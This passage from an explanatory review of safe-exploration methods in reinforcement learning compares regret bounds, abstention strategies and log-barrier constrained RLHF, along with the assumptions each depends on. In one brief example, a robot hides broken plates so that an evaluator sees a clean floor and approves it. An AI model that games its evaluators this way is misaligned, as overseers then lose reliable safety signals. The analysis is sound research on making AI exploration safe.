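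Like other regret bounds, this one can hold even when the agent has a small chance of disaster. A regret of 31,600 over a million steps is consistent with a 3% chance of entering a trap at the first step.

Kosoy's agent can outperform its advisor, whereas the newer method from Plaut and colleagues guarantees only that the agent does nearly as well as its mentor. But Kosoy's result requires a finite number of hypotheses and states. The newer method requires a perfect measure of the distance to earlier situations, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, a major unsolved problem. The mentor must also answer before the agent acts, which a human driver may not be able to do if the car asks for help a moment before a crash.

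### Declining to act

If no mentor is available, the agent may still be able to do nothing. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent whose existing policy works well in familiar situations and unpredictably elsewhere. In each round, the agent either commits (follows that policy) or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0, while committing earns at most 1 on average but can lose any amount. The agent sees a noisy version of the reward only when it commits.

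Each situation is a point in n-dimensional space, and its distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar the situation is. Committing is worthwhile at the origin, and the average reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. The situations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

Standard bandit algorithms begin by trying every action, which can be disastrous here. Suppose the reward for committing is 1 − Ld, where d is the distance, and extreme distances are common enough to make the average distance infinite. An agent that always commits in the first round then has infinite expected regret from that round alone.

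Caution can't keep regret low in every case either. Suppose every situation is at distance T, with L = 1 and T = 10,000. Committing might earn 1 in every situation or lose 9,999 in every situation, and the agent can find out which only by trying. If the two cases are equally likely, an agent that tries once risks losing 9,999, while one that never tries may miss out on 10,000. Either way, its expected regret is about 5,000 or more.

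The algorithm therefore always abstains in situations farther away than about ln T. It divides the remaining region into cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)). In each cube, it commits until the average reward is so low that, even with a margin of error added, committing must be harmful. It then abstains in that cube from that point on.

Inside the trusted region, the agent is as optimistic as an ordinary bandit algorithm. The limit on distance is what makes this tolerable. With L = 1 and a million rounds, the region extends to about 13.8, so a single commitment loses at most about 14 on average. Up to constants, the expected regret is at most

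$$(L + \sigma^2)\,T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1} + T\,P(\text{distance} \ge \ln T),$$

where σ measures the noise in the rewards.

The second term is the reward the agent misses by abstaining in distant situations. If the chance of a distance above r is e^(−r), this term is 1, however long the agent runs. If the chance is 1/r, the agent misses a reward of up to about 72,000 over a million rounds. Regret is sublinear in both cases, but in the second case the share of reward missed falls only as 1/ln T.

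An agent that always abstains has a regret of at most T, because committing never earns more than 1 on average. With n = 1 and constants set to one, the first term of the theorem's regret bound is larger than T until T reaches about 25 million, so for shorter runs the theorem gives a weaker guarantee than always abstaining does.

A longer horizon makes this agent bolder, whereas it makes an agent with a mentor more careful. Over a trillion rounds, the trusted region extends to 27.6 instead of 13.8, because the agent has more time to make up for a large loss. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that every error in their model can be repaired for some horizon T. The result therefore doesn't cover traps, and it is unsuitable if a death should count the same no matter how many patients come afterwards.

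The theorem also assumes that doing nothing is harmless. That may be true of a program that recommends investments, but a surgical robot could harm the patient by stopping halfway through an operation.

### Staying inside constraints

Developers of language models often want helpful answers that stay within limits on harm. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) require every policy that the agent runs during training to respect these limits, including policies it runs only to find out how to improve.

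Let V_r(θ) be the average total helpfulness of a policy with parameters θ, and let V_i(θ) be its average total score for the i-th kind of harmlessness. Each V_i(θ) must be at least b_i, and the margin V_i(θ) − b_i is how far the policy is from violating that constraint.

Primal-dual methods give each constraint a penalty weight, which rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls while the policy satisfies it with a margin. The policy maximises helpfulness minus the weighted violations. If a weight is too low, the policy becomes harmful, and the weight rises only after people have received harmful answers, even if the violations later average out or fade.

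The new algorithm instead maximises

$$V_r(\theta) + \eta \sum_i \log\big(V_i(\theta) - b_i\big).$$

The second term is a log barrier, which falls towards minus infinity as any margin approaches zero. In the gradient, each constraint is weighted by η divided by its margin. With η = 0.1, the weight is 0.2 at a margin of 0.5 and 10 at a margin of 0.01, so the push away from the boundary grows as the policy gets closer. A smaller η lets the policy get closer to the boundary and to maximum helpfulness.

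The agent must estimate both the margins and the gradient from people's answers. For the margins, evaluators judge whether individual trajectories are harmless enough. The agent subtracts an allowance for error from each margin estimate, which makes the push away from the boundary stronger than necessary.

To estimate the gradient, the agent changes the policy's parameters slightly in many random directions and runs each changed policy. Evaluators compare each result with one from the original policy, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The two runs in each comparison use the same random seed, so they are identical until the policies first choose different actions, which removes much of the random noise. Earlier methods of this kind tried only one direction at a time, which gives the right gradient on average but can be badly wrong in any single step.

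Finally, the agent limits the size of each step so that no margin loses more than half its value. Repeated halving could still bring a margin arbitrarily close to zero, so the proof also assumes that, near the boundary, there is always a direction that improves all the nearly violated constraints at once. The margins of the main policies then never fall below cη, where c is a positive constant, and those of the slightly changed policies never fall below cη/2.

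The constant c shrinks exponentially with the number of constraints. By the formula in the proof, it is at most 0.083 for one constraint and about 0.00001 for three.

### What safe exploration costs

Chen and colleagues prove that every policy stays within the constraints with probability at least 1 − Kδ, where K is the number of updates and δ the chance that the estimates are wrong in a given update. Up to logarithms and an error from the limits of the policy class, the final policy's helpfulness is within order ε of the best policy that satisfies the constraints. With d policy parameters, this takes, again up to logarithms,

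$$\epsilon^{-6} + d^3\epsilon^{-5} \text{ trajectories and } \epsilon^{-8} + d^5\epsilon^{-7} \text{ queries}.$$

For an error of 0.1, with constants set to one, the first terms are a million trajectories and 100 million queries. These come from about 100 updates, each using 10,000 trajectories, with 100 evaluators judging each trajectory. The algorithm needs this many judgements to estimate the margins accurately, because it divides by each margin and a small error in a small one has a large effect on the gradient. If the agent could observe the scores directly, it would still need on the order of a million trajectories, but no evaluators.

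Chen and colleagues emphasise that the leading terms don't depend on d. That is true as ε tends to zero, but at ε = 0.1 the other terms are larger than the leading ones for any policy with three or more parameters. With d = 8, these other terms come to about 51 million trajectories and 330 billion queries.

Two experiments compared the algorithm with a primal-dual method that learns from the same kinds of feedback. The first used an artificial environment with six states, three actions and three constraints. The second used a language model with three billion parameters, but the researchers trained only eight added parameters and used other models to simulate the human answers.

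| | Log barrier | Primal-dual |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial environment, less noise: policies violating a constraint | 0% | 66.6% |
| Artificial environment, more noise: policies violating a constraint | 0% | 68.9% |
| Language model: policies violating the constraint | 0% | 43.5% |
| Language model: smallest margin | +0.025 | −0.51 |
| Language model: final helpfulness (2.39 at the start) | 2.74 | 2.94 |

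The log barrier gained about 64% as much helpfulness as the primal-dual method. Part of the primal-dual method's advantage came from breaking the constraint, since its policies that respected the constraint had an average helpfulness of 2.86. Judging by the batch sizes, each language model run used about 157 million simulated answers, far too many to collect from people.

The tests also show that the method can stay safe in practice at batch sizes for which the theorem doesn't guarantee safety. In the artificial environment, a policy's total score can't exceed 6.7. If the simulated evaluators followed the standard logistic curve, the theorem's formula gives a margin of error above 60, even with the larger batches. The margin is this large because the formula, like the bounds that contain κ, allows for the flattest part of the curve.

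### When the requirements fail

The margin of error in this method accounts for random noise but not for bias. If evaluators systematically overrate a policy's harmlessness by 0.1, an estimated safety margin of 0.05 is really −0.05. The evaluator who sees only a photo of a clean floor would approve a robot that hides broken plates, and the log barrier would not stop the robot.

Correct labels can mislead too if developers use them to fit a model of harm. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that harm often has a heavy tail, because one accident can lead to others. Suppose 95% of a robot's runs cause 0.5 units of harm and 5% cause 20, and the average must not exceed 1. The true average is about 1.5. A fitted model that estimates the harm of the bad runs at 3 units still ranks all the runs and labels each one as safe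 or unsafe correctly. But its average is about 0.6, so the policy seems to meet the limit.

Li and colleagues argue that the Bradley–Terry model tends to make this kind of error. To correct it, they train the model to put unsafe runs at least a fixed distance above the threshold. They prove that this gives the estimated costs a heavier tail than the standard method does, but they don't prove that the estimated average is correct.

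The next table lists the main assumptions behind each guarantee.

| Requirement | Results that need it | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A safe mentor or advisor | Kosoy; Plaut and colleagues | The agent treats fatal actions as safe because the mentor takes them |
| A safe starting policy or way to abstain | Chen and colleagues; Liaw and Plaut | The agent does harm before it has learned anything, or by doing nothing |
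| Known limits on how fast rewards or constraint scores can change | Chen and colleagues; Liaw and Plaut | One update or commitment does more damage than the agent allowed for |
| Similar situations call for similar actions | Plaut and colleagues; Liaw and Plaut | The agent acts without asking in a dangerous situation that looks familiar |
| The truth is among the candidates | Kosoy (hypotheses); Plaut and colleagues (mentor policies) | The agent rules out real dangers, or keeps making mistakes |
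| Honest safety labels | Chen and colleagues | Harmful policies appear to satisfy the constraints |

An agent can't easily check these requirements by itself. For example, to find out whether an action is equally safe in two similar situations, it would have to ask about both or try the action in both.

Constraints on a policy's average also permit individual harmful acts, even if every requirement holds. Suppose each answer from a language model scores 1 if it is harmless and 0 if it is harmful, and the average must be at least 0.95. A policy that gives harmful answers 4% of the time satisfies the constraint with a margin of 0.01. If it gave a million answers during training, about 40,000 would be harmful, and all of them would count as safe exploration under the theorem.

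Raising the threshold to 1 would rule out such answers, but no policy can score above 1, so every margin would be zero or negative and the log barrier would be undefined. The method therefore has to allow some harm on average, and the starting policy must already do less harm than the allowed amount.
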